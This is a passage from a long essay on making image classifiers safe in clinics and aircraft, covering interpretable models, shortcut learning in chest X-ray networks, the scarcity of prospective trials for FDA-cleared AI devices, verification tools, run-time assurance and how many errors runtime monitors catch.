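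### Interpretable image models since 2025

Newer models have weakened the objection that interpretable models are less accurate. *AnyBottle* (2026) presents a concept bottleneck that needs no hand-labelled findings. On six image collections, it matched or exceeded the accuracy of the black box it learned from, with far fewer concepts than earlier methods. The interpretable retinal network that Djoumessi and colleagues designed in 2025 made screening by ophthalmologists faster and more accurate.

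The accuracy of an interpretable model still depends on its design. *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (2026) describes an artificial task with handwritten digits in which the correct label depended on separate channels of the image. A plain network was right 93.7% of the time, an ordinary prototype network 68.5%, and a prototype network designed for separate channels 97.8%. A maker who tried only the ordinary prototype network could honestly report that interpretability lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points. This is a problem for Rudin's rules, because a company that wants to sell a black box has little reason to look for the best interpretable alternative.

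Other researchers try to interpret networks that have already been trained. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026) extracts rules from the inner layers of a model for images of the digestive tract, without retraining the model, and also uses the rules to examine synthetic images. Information extracted after training can be less reliable than concepts built in from the start. When Koh and colleagues tried to recover bird attributes from a standard network's inner layers, 9% of the results were wrong, compared with 3% in a bottleneck model.

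Some of this work could help a developer or an auditor long before it helps a nurse. *AnyBottle* measures accuracy and the consistency of concepts, but neither shows whether a user makes better decisions. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, points out that a model can use prototypes without making their meaning clear to anyone.

### Does a clear model help a layperson?

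Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this with 3,800 laypeople in four experiments. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that multiplied each feature by a weight, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and added up the results. The model used either two or eight features. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predictions, which were the same for everyone.

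People who saw the two-feature model's weights were best at guessing what it would predict. But they did not follow its good predictions more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, although everyone would have done better on average by accepting them. The model priced the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

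The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, it reappeared among participants who received no warning. Those who saw a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms corrected the model more, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference for them. The message acted as a built-in check, but it was unrealistically accurate because the researchers had chosen the odd apartments and there were no false alarms.

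The best reply on Rudin's side is that the experiments varied only what people saw, since every group used the same simple, interpretable model. A maker could sell such a model, hide the weights until someone asks for them, and add a warning about unusual cases. The main benefit of interpretability would then come before the model is used, when developers and regulators examine it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues relied on this benefit, since they had to read the weight for bathrooms to design the misleading apartment. Rudin's medical example is a network that used the word "portable", printed on some X-rays, as a clue to disease. Anyone who could read the model would have noticed this, and patients would have been safer even if no nurse ever looked at an explanation.

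This reply is persuasive for flaws that affect many cases. It is less persuasive for the nurse's 80 errors, because an equally accurate interpretable classifier would make just as many. An ophthalmologist could catch some of them by checking the displayed findings, but a nurse who cannot recognise a haemorrhage could not tell whether the model had found a real one, and so would still need a warning.

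A forager may be better off, because a layperson can often check a mushroom's features without knowing its species. If an app reports "edible: no ring on the stem, no sac at the base", the forager can look for the ring and dig up the base, which the photograph may not show. A sac would contradict the app's stated reason, and the forager could throw the mushroom away without knowing that it was a death cap.

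## The view that testing before release is enough

Testing a black box thoroughly would not remove the nurse's 80 errors either. People who would rely on testing accept this. They ask whether patients do better with the classifier than without it, and researchers can find out with a trial even if nobody understands the weights.

### Judging a classifier like a drug

Supporters of this view cite medicine as their main precedent. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Some treatments that had a convincing explanation did harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed otherwise. In another trial, people at high risk of lung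 cancer who took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancer than the control group, and more of them died. About half of the drugs that reach the last phase of testing fail, even though their developers had a theory of why they should work.

Doctors' judgement is often opaque too. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses may not be able to say what the adjustment is based on, and an equally qualified colleague might choose differently. A classifier's accuracy is at least easy to measure. If a hospital rejects the more accurate of two models because nobody can explain it, some patients will go undiagnosed as a result. This objection applies to a blanket demand for explanations, but not to Rudin's stricter rule, which bans a black box only when an interpretable model performs equally well.

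Critics of black boxes often cite a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than average, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. Supporters of testing reply that the network was right about patients who receive the usual care, and that it should not be used to decide who needs that care. But testing the network on old hospital records would have confirmed its low estimate for patients with asthma. A trial that used it to allocate beds could have exposed the problem only by denying some of these patients intensive care. A person who could read the model might have noticed the problem before any such trial.

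In its strongest form, this view requires much more than one accuracy figure. The maker would state exactly what the classifier is for, as a drug label does, and test it on data from many places to find the conditions in which it becomes inaccurate. The maker would then limit its use accordingly. Users of IDx-DR, for example, must take their photographs with one named camera model. A prospective trial, which collects new data according to a plan, would compare the classifier with current practice and measure effects that matter to patients. Audits would continue after release.

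### Who verifies the answers?

Duede argues that opacity does not matter when people can verify the outputs, which lends this view some support. Scientists use networks for slow but well-understood work, such as identifying galaxies, and can check the results by other means. In a trial, specialists check a retinal classifier by grading every eye themselves. After the trial, nobody grades the nurse's photographs, so the nurse has to assume that they resemble those in the trial.

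Duede does not think good test results are enough to justify this assumption. Training can produce many networks that do equally well on a test set but behave differently in use. Suppose one retinal network relies on lesions and another relies partly on a tint that one clinic's camera adds to its photographs. If all the test photographs come from that clinic, both networks might score 92%. Unusual cases are also a problem, because in many fields they are much more common than a bell curve would suggest, and a test set contains only some of them.

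The review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. The nurse's classifier is close to autonomous, because nobody in the clinic can assess a retina without it.

### A network that could recognise the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, showed that a good test result can depend on where the test images come from. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained a neural network on images from the first two systems, then tested it on other patients from those systems and on patients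 from Indiana.

The team measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the network gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The network reached 0.931 at the two hospitals whose X-rays it was trained on and 0.815 in Indiana. When the team set the threshold to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, the network correctly ruled out pneumonia in 71% of the X-rays without it at the two training hospitals, but only 23% in Indiana.

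The mix of hospitals had inflated the first result. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH. A rule that ignored the image and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one had an AUC of 0.861. The published figures imply that about 92% of the test images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. If each image with pneumonia is paired with each image without it, the rule ranks $0.92 \times 0.80$, or 74%, of the pairs correctly. In another 25%, both images came from the same hospital, so the rule ties them and gets half credit, which brings the total to 86%. On Mount Sinai's images alone the network's AUC was 0.805, and on the NIH's alone it was 0.733.

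A network can learn this rule because X-rays contain clues to where they were taken. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, did so correctly for more than 99.9% of the images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side, but most other parts of the image also indicated the hospital.

To test whether the pneumonia network used such clues, Zech and colleagues built five training collections. Each had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The collections differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

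| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on data from the training hospitals and the worse it did on data from Indiana. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a network relies on a feature that occurs with the disease in the training data but is not a sign of it.

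The Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 of the 3,807 Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia. Networks trained on X-rays from a single hospital did about as well in Indiana as at that hospital, so accuracy does not always fall at a new site. The hospitals also labelled their images differently. At Mount Sinai, a case was labelled positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

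### COVID-19 networks that read the markers

Early in the pandemic, many developers took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other people from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a collection of this kind, with 408 positive images from publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. They made a second collection from the Valencia region of Spain, with 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images. They trained networks on each collection and tested them on both.

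DeGrave (2024) reports in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* that the networks had AUCs above 0.99 on new images from their own collection, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on images from the other one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so they lost roughly half of their advantage over chance. Nine other network designs, including some built specifically for COVID-19, also did worse on the other collection.

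To find the cause, DeGrave and colleagues edited the images. In one pair, they swapped the left and right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive X-ray and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the odds for the positive X-ray as much, and only four raised the odds for the negative one as much. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where they tended to be in the positive ones, also multiplied the estimated odds by about 700.

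Both teams found the problem by testing at another hospital, which supports the demand for wider testing. But DeGrave and colleagues warn that such a test can miss a shortcut that also works at the second hospital. For example, a network can infer a patient's sex from an X-ray anywhere, which helps it predict the disease wherever more men than women have it. They conclude that developers should also have to examine what a network relies on before doctors use it.

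A classifier that relies on a shortcut can do well in tests at many hospitals and still be useless. DeGrave describes networks for detecting a collapsed lung that relied on chest drains, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. Such a network could miss the untreated patients who need it most. A trial among new arrivals in an emergency department would be more likely to reveal the flaw.

Shortcuts are still a concern with newer models. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) notes that they are not limited to COVID-19 or to certain network designs, and that adding training data does not necessarily remove them. Careful collection may help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* presents programs that each test for a particular shortcut. In these tests, sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in one popular COVID-19 collection,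 but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. The positive images in DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish collection came from one of those three, but the negative images came from elsewhere. A clean set of images can therefore become misleading when a developer combines it with another.

Built-in checks might not have caught these errors either. A network that relies on a marker can give a wrong answer a high score, which would pass a threshold. A check based on distance to the training images might have detected that the Indiana X-rays were different, since Zech and colleagues' second network could recognise them 96% of the time. But it would probably have flagged almost all of them, whether the network's answers were right or wrong, so the hospital would have learned that the network was unsuited to its images but not which answers to doubt.

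### How many devices have been through a trial

Few medical classifiers on sale have had the testing that this view calls for. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025, and could link only 34 of the 1,357 to a registered prospective trial. Twelve had posted results in the trial register, and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. They found trials for three of the 1,059 radiology devices.

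Of the 34 trials, 25 had 500 or fewer participants, and only nine reported any results for subgroups such as women or older people. Suppose a trial of 300 patients includes 30 from one ethnic group, and the classifier is right about 24 of them. Its true accuracy for that group could plausibly be between 61% and 92%, so the trial could not show whether it works as well for that group as for other patients.

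Three trials had a main outcome that patients would notice, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function in daily life. Another 28 measured diagnostic accuracy or some other indirect sign of benefit. Indirect signs are weaker evidence, but where an effective treatment exists, a careful measurement of a screening device's accuracy still provides considerable evidence about whether the device will help.

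The count depends on how the team searched. They took trial numbers from the FDA's public summary of each device and looked for publications linked to those numbers. They also searched a medical database for the device names together with words such as "mortality". They could have missed trials whose numbers were not in the summaries, unregistered studies and manufacturers' unpublished tests. Some summaries were not accessible in full. The team's breakdown also classes four of the 34 "prospective" trials as retrospective, meaning they used existing data.

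Looser definitions of testing give higher numbers. MedTech Dive reported on an earlier analysis that found 148 devices with prospective validation, counting any test on data collected after the study began, but only 22 of those had been tested in a randomised trial. Hayes (2025) reported in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA* that 505 of 903 devices had some kind of clinical performance study when the FDA cleared them. The true number of prospective tests is therefore probably well above 34, but randomised trials are rare by any of these counts.

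Abulibdeh and colleagues attribute the shortage to regulatory, economic and practical barriers that reinforce one another. Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale and usually requires no new trial. Investors reward clearance more than proof of benefit. Developers also update their software so often that the tested version may be obsolete before a trial ends. The team proposes tests on varied existing data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 people around the time of clearance, and then a trial of at least 2,000 that measures patients' health.

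### Can an average protect a single patient?

Supporters of testing and supporters of built-in checks both need evidence from where the classifier is used. A clinic has to know how accurate the classifier is on its own patients, and a check needs a threshold that suits the clinic's photographs. If specialists graded several hundred of those photographs, the clinic could use some to set the threshold and the rest to measure how well the classifier and the check perform. Both sides also need someone to notice when conditions change. A hospital's new equipment may make a classifier less accurate but doesn't change a pill, so a classifier's trial results can go out of date much faster than a drug's. Regulators could require monitoring after release.

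The two sides disagree about how useful an average accuracy figure is. Suppose the nurse's classifier got 920 of 1,000 eyes right in a good trial. Its true accuracy under those conditions is probably between 90% and 94%, and the clinic should expect about 80 errors in the next 1,000 verdicts. But the nurse cannot tell from the trial which verdicts will be wrong. Showing that a failure is extremely rare would also take far more cases.

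Supporters of testing can answer that medicine routinely accepts this. A doctor who prescribes a drug that helps most patients rarely knows in advance which ones it won't help. The classifier should be judged against what would happen without it. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 patients have retinopathy and the classifier misses 40 of them. If only half of the 200 would otherwise have seen an ophthalmologist, 100 would have gone undiagnosed. Refusing to use the classifier until someone invents a good check would therefore leave 60 more people undiagnosed.

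This is a strong argument for using the classifier, but not for using it without a check. If the check described earlier catches 30 of the 40 missed cases and an ophthalmologist then diagnoses them correctly, only 10 people with the disease go home untreated. The check would also lead to up to 100 unnecessary appointments. A trial could measure both effects by comparing the classifier with and without the check, so a supporter of testing has no reason in principle to reject the check.

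The comparison with drugs also fails because a patient may not notice a classifier's mistake. A patient whose painkiller does not work will notice and can come back. Early retinopathy often has no symptoms, so someone the nurse wrongly sends home may not find out until the next screening or until their sight gets worse.

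## The view that safety must come from the surrounding system

Safety engineers would accept that some of the nurse's patients will get a wrong verdict and design the clinic so that these verdicts do little harm. The textbook chapter *Safety* recommends treating every trained model as an unreliable component. It borrows an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does, the pressure will be higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas at a set pressure makes even a thin-walled tank safer. On this view, making a classifier more accurate is like thickening the walls, because it makes failures less likely without limiting the harm they do.

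Engineers have a further reason to look beyond the component. Their usual methods for making software reliable do not work on a trained network.

### What happens to ordinary software assurance

Suppose a drug pump must never deliver more than 10 millilitres per hour. An engineer writes this as a requirement and records which lines of the pump's code implement it. A line that implements no requirement is suspect, because it might do something nobody asked for. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) points out that engineers cannot trace anything in a learned component's source code to a requirement. The code only multiplies and adds, and the behaviour comes from the weights. Engineers can write requirements for the training data instead, such as the weather and times of day that the images must cover.

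Next, a second engineer reads the pump's code to see whether it meets the requirement. Reading a network's weights would reveal almost nothing. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, compares a large network to a multiplication program that looks up its answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If the program passes 120 tests, those 120 answers are right, but the next one could be wrong. If the program does long multiplication instead, a reader can see why the method works for all numbers and use the tests to confirm it. Worden believes that nobody can construct a similar theory of why a large network works.

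Engineers also test every branch of a program. The line "if the dose exceeds 10, stop" has two branches, so the tests must include a dose above 10 and one below. In a typical network, processing a single photograph runs almost every line of code, so one test gives nearly complete coverage but shows very little. Researchers have proposed substitutes, such as the share of units that at least one test image switches on, and *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) reviews several. But a unit, unlike a branch, does not correspond to a case that someone intended the program to handle. Testing every input is also impossible, because the number of different colour images of 512 by 512 pixels has about 1.9 million digits.

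Finally, if the pump delivers 11 millilitres, an engineer can find the faulty line of code, correct it and repeat the tests. When a network misses a haemorrhage, there is no such line to correct, though its developers can add similar photographs and retrain it. Retraining may change every weight, so the network could start making mistakes on eyes it used to classify correctly.

Retraining may also fix less than the developers hope. A Stanford team tested more than 500 image models on five aspects of reliability, including calibration and the detection of unfamiliar images. According to a summary by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, almost all the changes to training improved only one of the five. The main exception was starting from a network already trained on a related task.

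### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Engineers could skip these steps if tests alone showed that failures were rare enough. Suppose a component fails with probability $p$ on each trial, independently of the others. The probability of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that would still produce such a clean run 5% of the time, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

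$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. After $n$ trials without a failure, an engineer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. After 3,000 such trials, for example, the bound is about one failure in 1,000.

The most critical aircraft systems must fail less than about once in a billion hours. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers would have to run one copy for three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure. With 10,000 copies running continuously, the test would still take 34 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation for a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They found that one copy would run for 1.14 million years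 on average before its first failure, and added that such systems usually cost too much to test more than ten copies.

Repairing faults during the test does not shorten it enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the requirement, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years. The problem is worse for a retrained network, because it is a new program and earlier clean trials no longer count towards its $n$.

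Faster computers have allowed engineers to run far more simulated tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say the main doubt is then whether the test equipment, and the program that marks each answer right or wrong, can be trusted. For a runway camera, engineers would also need to know that the simulated images are close enough to real ones. They also couldn't count ten video frames of the same runway, taken within a second, as ten independent trials.

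This argument is much weaker in a clinic. Nobody claims that the nurse's classifier fails only once in a billion uses, and a test on a few thousand photographs can measure an error rate of 8% quite precisely. The reason to design the clinic around the classifier's errors is that they are common.

### What a proof can show in 2026

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs. In 2018, Huang and colleagues found that the available verification methods worked only on small networks or gave approximate answers. The tools have improved since. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), compares 13 of them.

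In most of the competition's image problems, a tool must determine whether a network would give the same answer if every pixel changed slightly. Suppose the gap between the network's raw scores for "disease" and "healthy" is $4a - 2b$, where $a$ and $b$ are two pixel values. For a photograph with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.3$, the gap is 1.4. If each value can change by up to 0.01, the smallest possible gap is $4 \times 0.49 - 2 \times 0.31 = 1.34$. This is still positive, so the network classifies every image in the range as "disease". In a deep network, the calculated range tends to become too wide as the calculation moves through the layers, and the tool can no longer tell whether the gap stays positive. The best tools then split the problem into smaller cases and calculate a range for each.

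One set of problems came from six networks that their developers had trained to make such proofs easier. The most accurate correctly classified 85.4% of small photographs of ten kinds of object, compared with 93.5% for the ordinary network in Geifman and El-Yaniv's tests. For 60.3% of the photographs, the winning tool proved that changing each pixel by up to 2 brightness steps out of 255 could not alter the network's correct answer. For another 14.3%, it reached no result within 1,000 seconds. Two other networks, tested against changes of up to 8 steps, classified about 58% of the photographs correctly, and the proofs covered about 35%.

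Tools can prove broader properties when the input is only a few numbers. In another set of problems, two to six numbers describe the state of a machine, and the tool must prove that a safety condition holds in every state within set limits. Tools can sometimes handle large networks too. One problem set used a network with 138 million weights, although some of its questions involved changes to a single pixel.

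None of these image proofs shows that a verdict is correct. If a network misses a lesion, a tool may be able to prove that the network also misses it in every similar image. Nobody can prove that the network recognises all diseased eyes, because that would require a specification of a diseased eye, and none exists. The image changes covered by the proofs can also be tiny compared with those in a clinic. In one set of problems, the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample.

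### Containing the errors

If neither tests nor proofs can show that a classifier is safe enough, engineers can limit what happens when it is wrong. The best-known way to do this is the simplex design, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha. It works as follows:

1. A complex component, such as a neural network, proposes an action.
2. A monitor checks whether the whole system is still in a state from which it can reach safety.
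3. If it is not, or soon will not be, a switch gives control to a simple component that engineers have verified.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe this as separating capability from authority. The network may be far more capable than the simple component, but it controls the machine only while the monitor's conditions hold. The simple component does not have to do the same job as the network; on a drone, for example, it might only be able to hover.

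Engineers call this approach run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which a filter modifies the network's command instead of replacing the network. If the network commands a bank of 25 degrees and the limit is 15, the filter could reduce the command to 15.

A clinic can also limit what the classifier's output can trigger. It could let "refer" book an appointment automatically but not let "no need to refer" cancel one that a doctor has made. Rescreening every patient after twelve months may catch disease that the classifier missed the first time, though it may miss the same faint lesion again.

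Other problems become visible only over many cases, and engineers look for them through drift monitoring. Suppose the classifier normally refers 20% of patients, and the clinic sees 200 a week. The classifier should refer about 40 of them, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200 \times 0.2 \times 0.8}$, or 5.7. If the clinic investigates whenever the number is more than three standard deviations from 40, the limits are 23 and 57. A week with 70 referrals would then prompt someone to look for a cause, such as a new camera or a different group of patients.

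Smaller changes take longer to detect. If the referral rate rose to 24%, a typical week would have 48 referrals, which is within the limits. Over ten weeks the total would be about 480, above the upper limit of 453 for 2,000 patients. By then, the nurse would have acted on most of the 2,000 verdicts. Drift monitoring also cannot show which verdicts are wrong or detect a change that adds as many false referrals as missed diseases. A clinic can find such changes by having a specialist grade a random sample from each batch.

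Zheng and colleagues note that a change in the data can invalidate the tests used to set a check's threshold, so the clinic may have to set the threshold again even if the classifier is as accurate as before.

### A landing aid with a fallback

In *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues outline a system that finds the runway during an aircraft's approach. A network receives images from an ordinary camera and two kinds of infrared camera, because no single type can see through snow, fog and heavy rain. One monitor compares each result with earlier ones, and another looks for the runway's outline in perspective without using a neural network. The team had built only a small part of the system.

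Suppose such an aircraft also has a conventional autopilot routine as a fallback. The routine abandons the landing and climbs away, using satellite positioning and motion sensors but no camera. The network estimates that the aircraft is 10 metres left of the runway's centre line, and satellite positioning puts it 12 metres left. The switch accepts differences of up to 20 metres, so the network keeps control. A tenth of a second later, the network mistakes a parallel road for the runway, and its estimate jumps to 180 metres. An aircraft cannot move sideways that fast, and the satellite position has hardly changed, so the switch starts the climb.

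The switch must trigger the climb while the aircraft is still high enough to recover. At 70 metres per second on a 3-degree descent, the aircraft descends 3.7 metres every second. If the switch takes two seconds to react and the aircraft sinks another 30 metres before it starts to climb, it needs about 37 metres. The designers might therefore require the pilot to take over at 60 metres. They can calculate this limit without knowing how the network works, and they can trace, review and test the switch and the climb routine like any other software.

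### When the check and the classifier fail together

If the network made a dangerous error on one approach in 1,000, and the switch missed one in 1,000 of those errors, only one approach in a million would go wrong. Testing for that rate directly would take three million approaches without a failure. Testing the network and the switch separately would take only about 3,000 trials each, but engineers would have to test the switch on artificial errors, because collecting 3,000 real ones would take about three million approaches. They would then have to assume that the switch detects real errors equally well.

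Butler and Finelli criticise a similar assumption, that separately written programs fail independently, in systems where three such programs vote on each answer. If each program fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But if the programs tend to fail on the same inputs, the true rate could be thousands of times higher, and showing that it isn't would take as long as testing the whole system. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of them, so if failures were independent, two versions would fail together on about one input in two million. Shared failures were much more common than independence would predict.

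Human programmers wrote those programs, but the same objection applies to built-in checks. Suppose the nurse's classifier misses 40 of 200 diseased eyes, and a second network, trained on the same photographs, also misses 40. If their errors were independent, both would miss about 8 of the same eyes. If both miss the same kind of faint lesion, they might share 30 errors, and the second network would catch only 10 of the first one's 40. A check that uses the classifier's own features has even less independent information. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes such a check, based on how the landing network represents the scene. If the network does not represent an obstacle, the check will probably miss it too.

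Such checks can still be useful in a clinic even if they share some of the network's errors. Xiao and colleagues found that SelfChecker caught 49% of a network's errors. They counted real errors, so the figure already reflects any tendency of the check and the network to fail together. The nurse's classifier makes enough errors to measure a check in the same way, but an aircraft system that rarely fails does not. Even a measured rate may stop applying under distribution shift.

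The other reply is that vision often has no simple independent channel. Forsberg and colleagues say that no other method comes close to deep networks at detecting and classifying objects. In their example, satellite positioning can reveal that the network has mistaken a road for the runway, but not that a fire truck is on the runway. An infrared camera might show the truck, but another network would probably have to recognise it.

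The clinic also lacks a simple rule for deciding when to use its safe fallback, the ophthalmologist. A letter chart tests eyesight without a photograph, but early retinopathy often does not affect sight. If engineers could write a simple, verified program that recognised diseased retinas, the clinic would not need the network. Unless the clinic refers every patient, it has to use a built-in check to choose whom to refer, even though the check may fail on some of the same images as the classifier.

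## How many errors the checks catch, and at what cost

If a clinic uses a built-in check to decide whom to refer, its patients depend on how well the check separates wrong verdicts from right ones. The case for built-in checks depends on their catching a large share of errors without withholding too many correct verdicts. Researchers have now compared enough checks side by side to show when they achieve this, and the results are much more mixed than the figures inventors publish for their own tools.

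### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario and colleagues score every check with the same three numbers, each a share of all inputs:

- The safety gain is the share that the network gets wrong and the check rejects.
- The residual hazard is the share that the network gets wrong and the check accepts.
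- The availability cost is the share that the network gets right and the check rejects.

Zoppi and colleagues write these quantities as $\varphi_m$, $\varepsilon_w$ and $\varphi_c$. Out of 1,000 verdicts, the nurse's check withheld 50 wrong ones and 100 correct ones, and missed 30 errors, so its safety gain is 5%, its residual hazard is 3% and its availability cost is 10%.

Even a check that rejects answers at random has a safety gain, because some of the answers it rejects will be wrong. It therefore helps to also calculate the error rate among the accepted answers and the number of errors that rejecting the same share of answers at random would have caught.

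### Three checks on runway images

Dario and colleagues tested their checks on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which appeared in the training data. A small network had to draw a box around the runway in each image. They counted an image as hazardous if the network missed the runway, drew a box in the wrong place, or drew a box whose overlap with the true one was less than 70% of the area the two covered together. By this strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images.

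The three checks were the rules for the aircraft's position and angle, the four simple image measurements, and a box monitor fitted to the network's correct detections in training. The table gives the results per 1,000 images. Its last column and last row were calculated from the published figures.

| Check | Hazardous, rejected | Hazardous, accepted | Fine, rejected | Error rate among accepted |
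|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Position rules | 46 | 156 | 159 | 19.6% |
| Image measurements | 41 | 161 | 150 | 19.9% |
| Box monitor | 40 | 162 | 66 | 18.1% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 17.7% |
| Random rejection of the same share as all three | 82 | 120 | 326 | 20.2% |

Together, the three checks rejected 408 of every 1,000 images. Of these, 97 were hazardous, almost half of all the hazardous images, and the other 311 were fine. Of the 592 images the checks accepted, 105 were hazardous, so the error rate among accepted images fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Rejecting 408 images at random would have caught about 82 hazardous ones.

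The box monitor was the most selective. It rejected 106 images, 40 of them hazardous, while rejecting 106 at random would have caught about 21 hazardous ones. The position rules and the image measurements did so little better than chance that the difference could be due to sampling. Adding the image measurements to the other two checks removed another 131 images, 23 of them hazardous. That is 17.6%, the same as the error rate among the images the other two had accepted, so the extra check did no better than random rejection on these images.

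The position rules reject images taken outside the conditions the system was designed for. A designer may want this even when the network happens to be right, so counting these rejections as lost service is arguably unfair. Dario and colleagues also reported only one setting for each check, and looser limits might have given a better balance between catching errors and keeping good images. Even so, they concluded that their monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

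### Fog, blur and noise

The image measurements did far better when the team damaged the images. The team used five kinds of damage at three strengths each. It tested only the image measurements and the box monitor, since damaging an image does not change the aircraft's recorded position. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of the images, but the image measurements rejected every image, so no error got through. They also rejected every image in four other conditions, including the strongest change of brightness.

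The box monitor did badly on noisy images. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on more than four fifths of the images, but the monitor rejected 13.2% of them, and only about a third of those rejected were hazardous. Rejecting images at random would have worked better. This is probably because the monitor examines the values behind each box the network draws, so it has nothing to examine when noise makes the network miss the runway altogether.

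The image measurements had weaknesses too. In the heaviest fog, the network was still right on 70.7% of the images, but the check rejected 94.7% of them all. The rejected images were hazardous about as often as foggy images in general, so the check had picked up the fog but did not separate good detections from bad ones. With one kind of blur at medium strength, 386 of every 1,000 images were hazardous, and the check accepted 327 of those.

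A check that recognises fog may be all a pilot needs, because the pilot can then stop using the system until the weather clears. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable in rare conditions. A nurse whose photographs all fail such a check could clean the lens and retake them. On a normal day with a clean lens, however, the check would catch few of the 80 errors.

### What a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would miss

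The runway results fit an earlier argument by some of the same researchers. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) asked how many errors a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch. They simulated one by mixing ordinary test images with unfamiliar ones and keeping track of which were which. They did this for two networks and 27 collections of unfamiliar images. Some collections contained new classes, some contained images that the team had brightened, blurred or pixelated, and some contained adversarial attacks.

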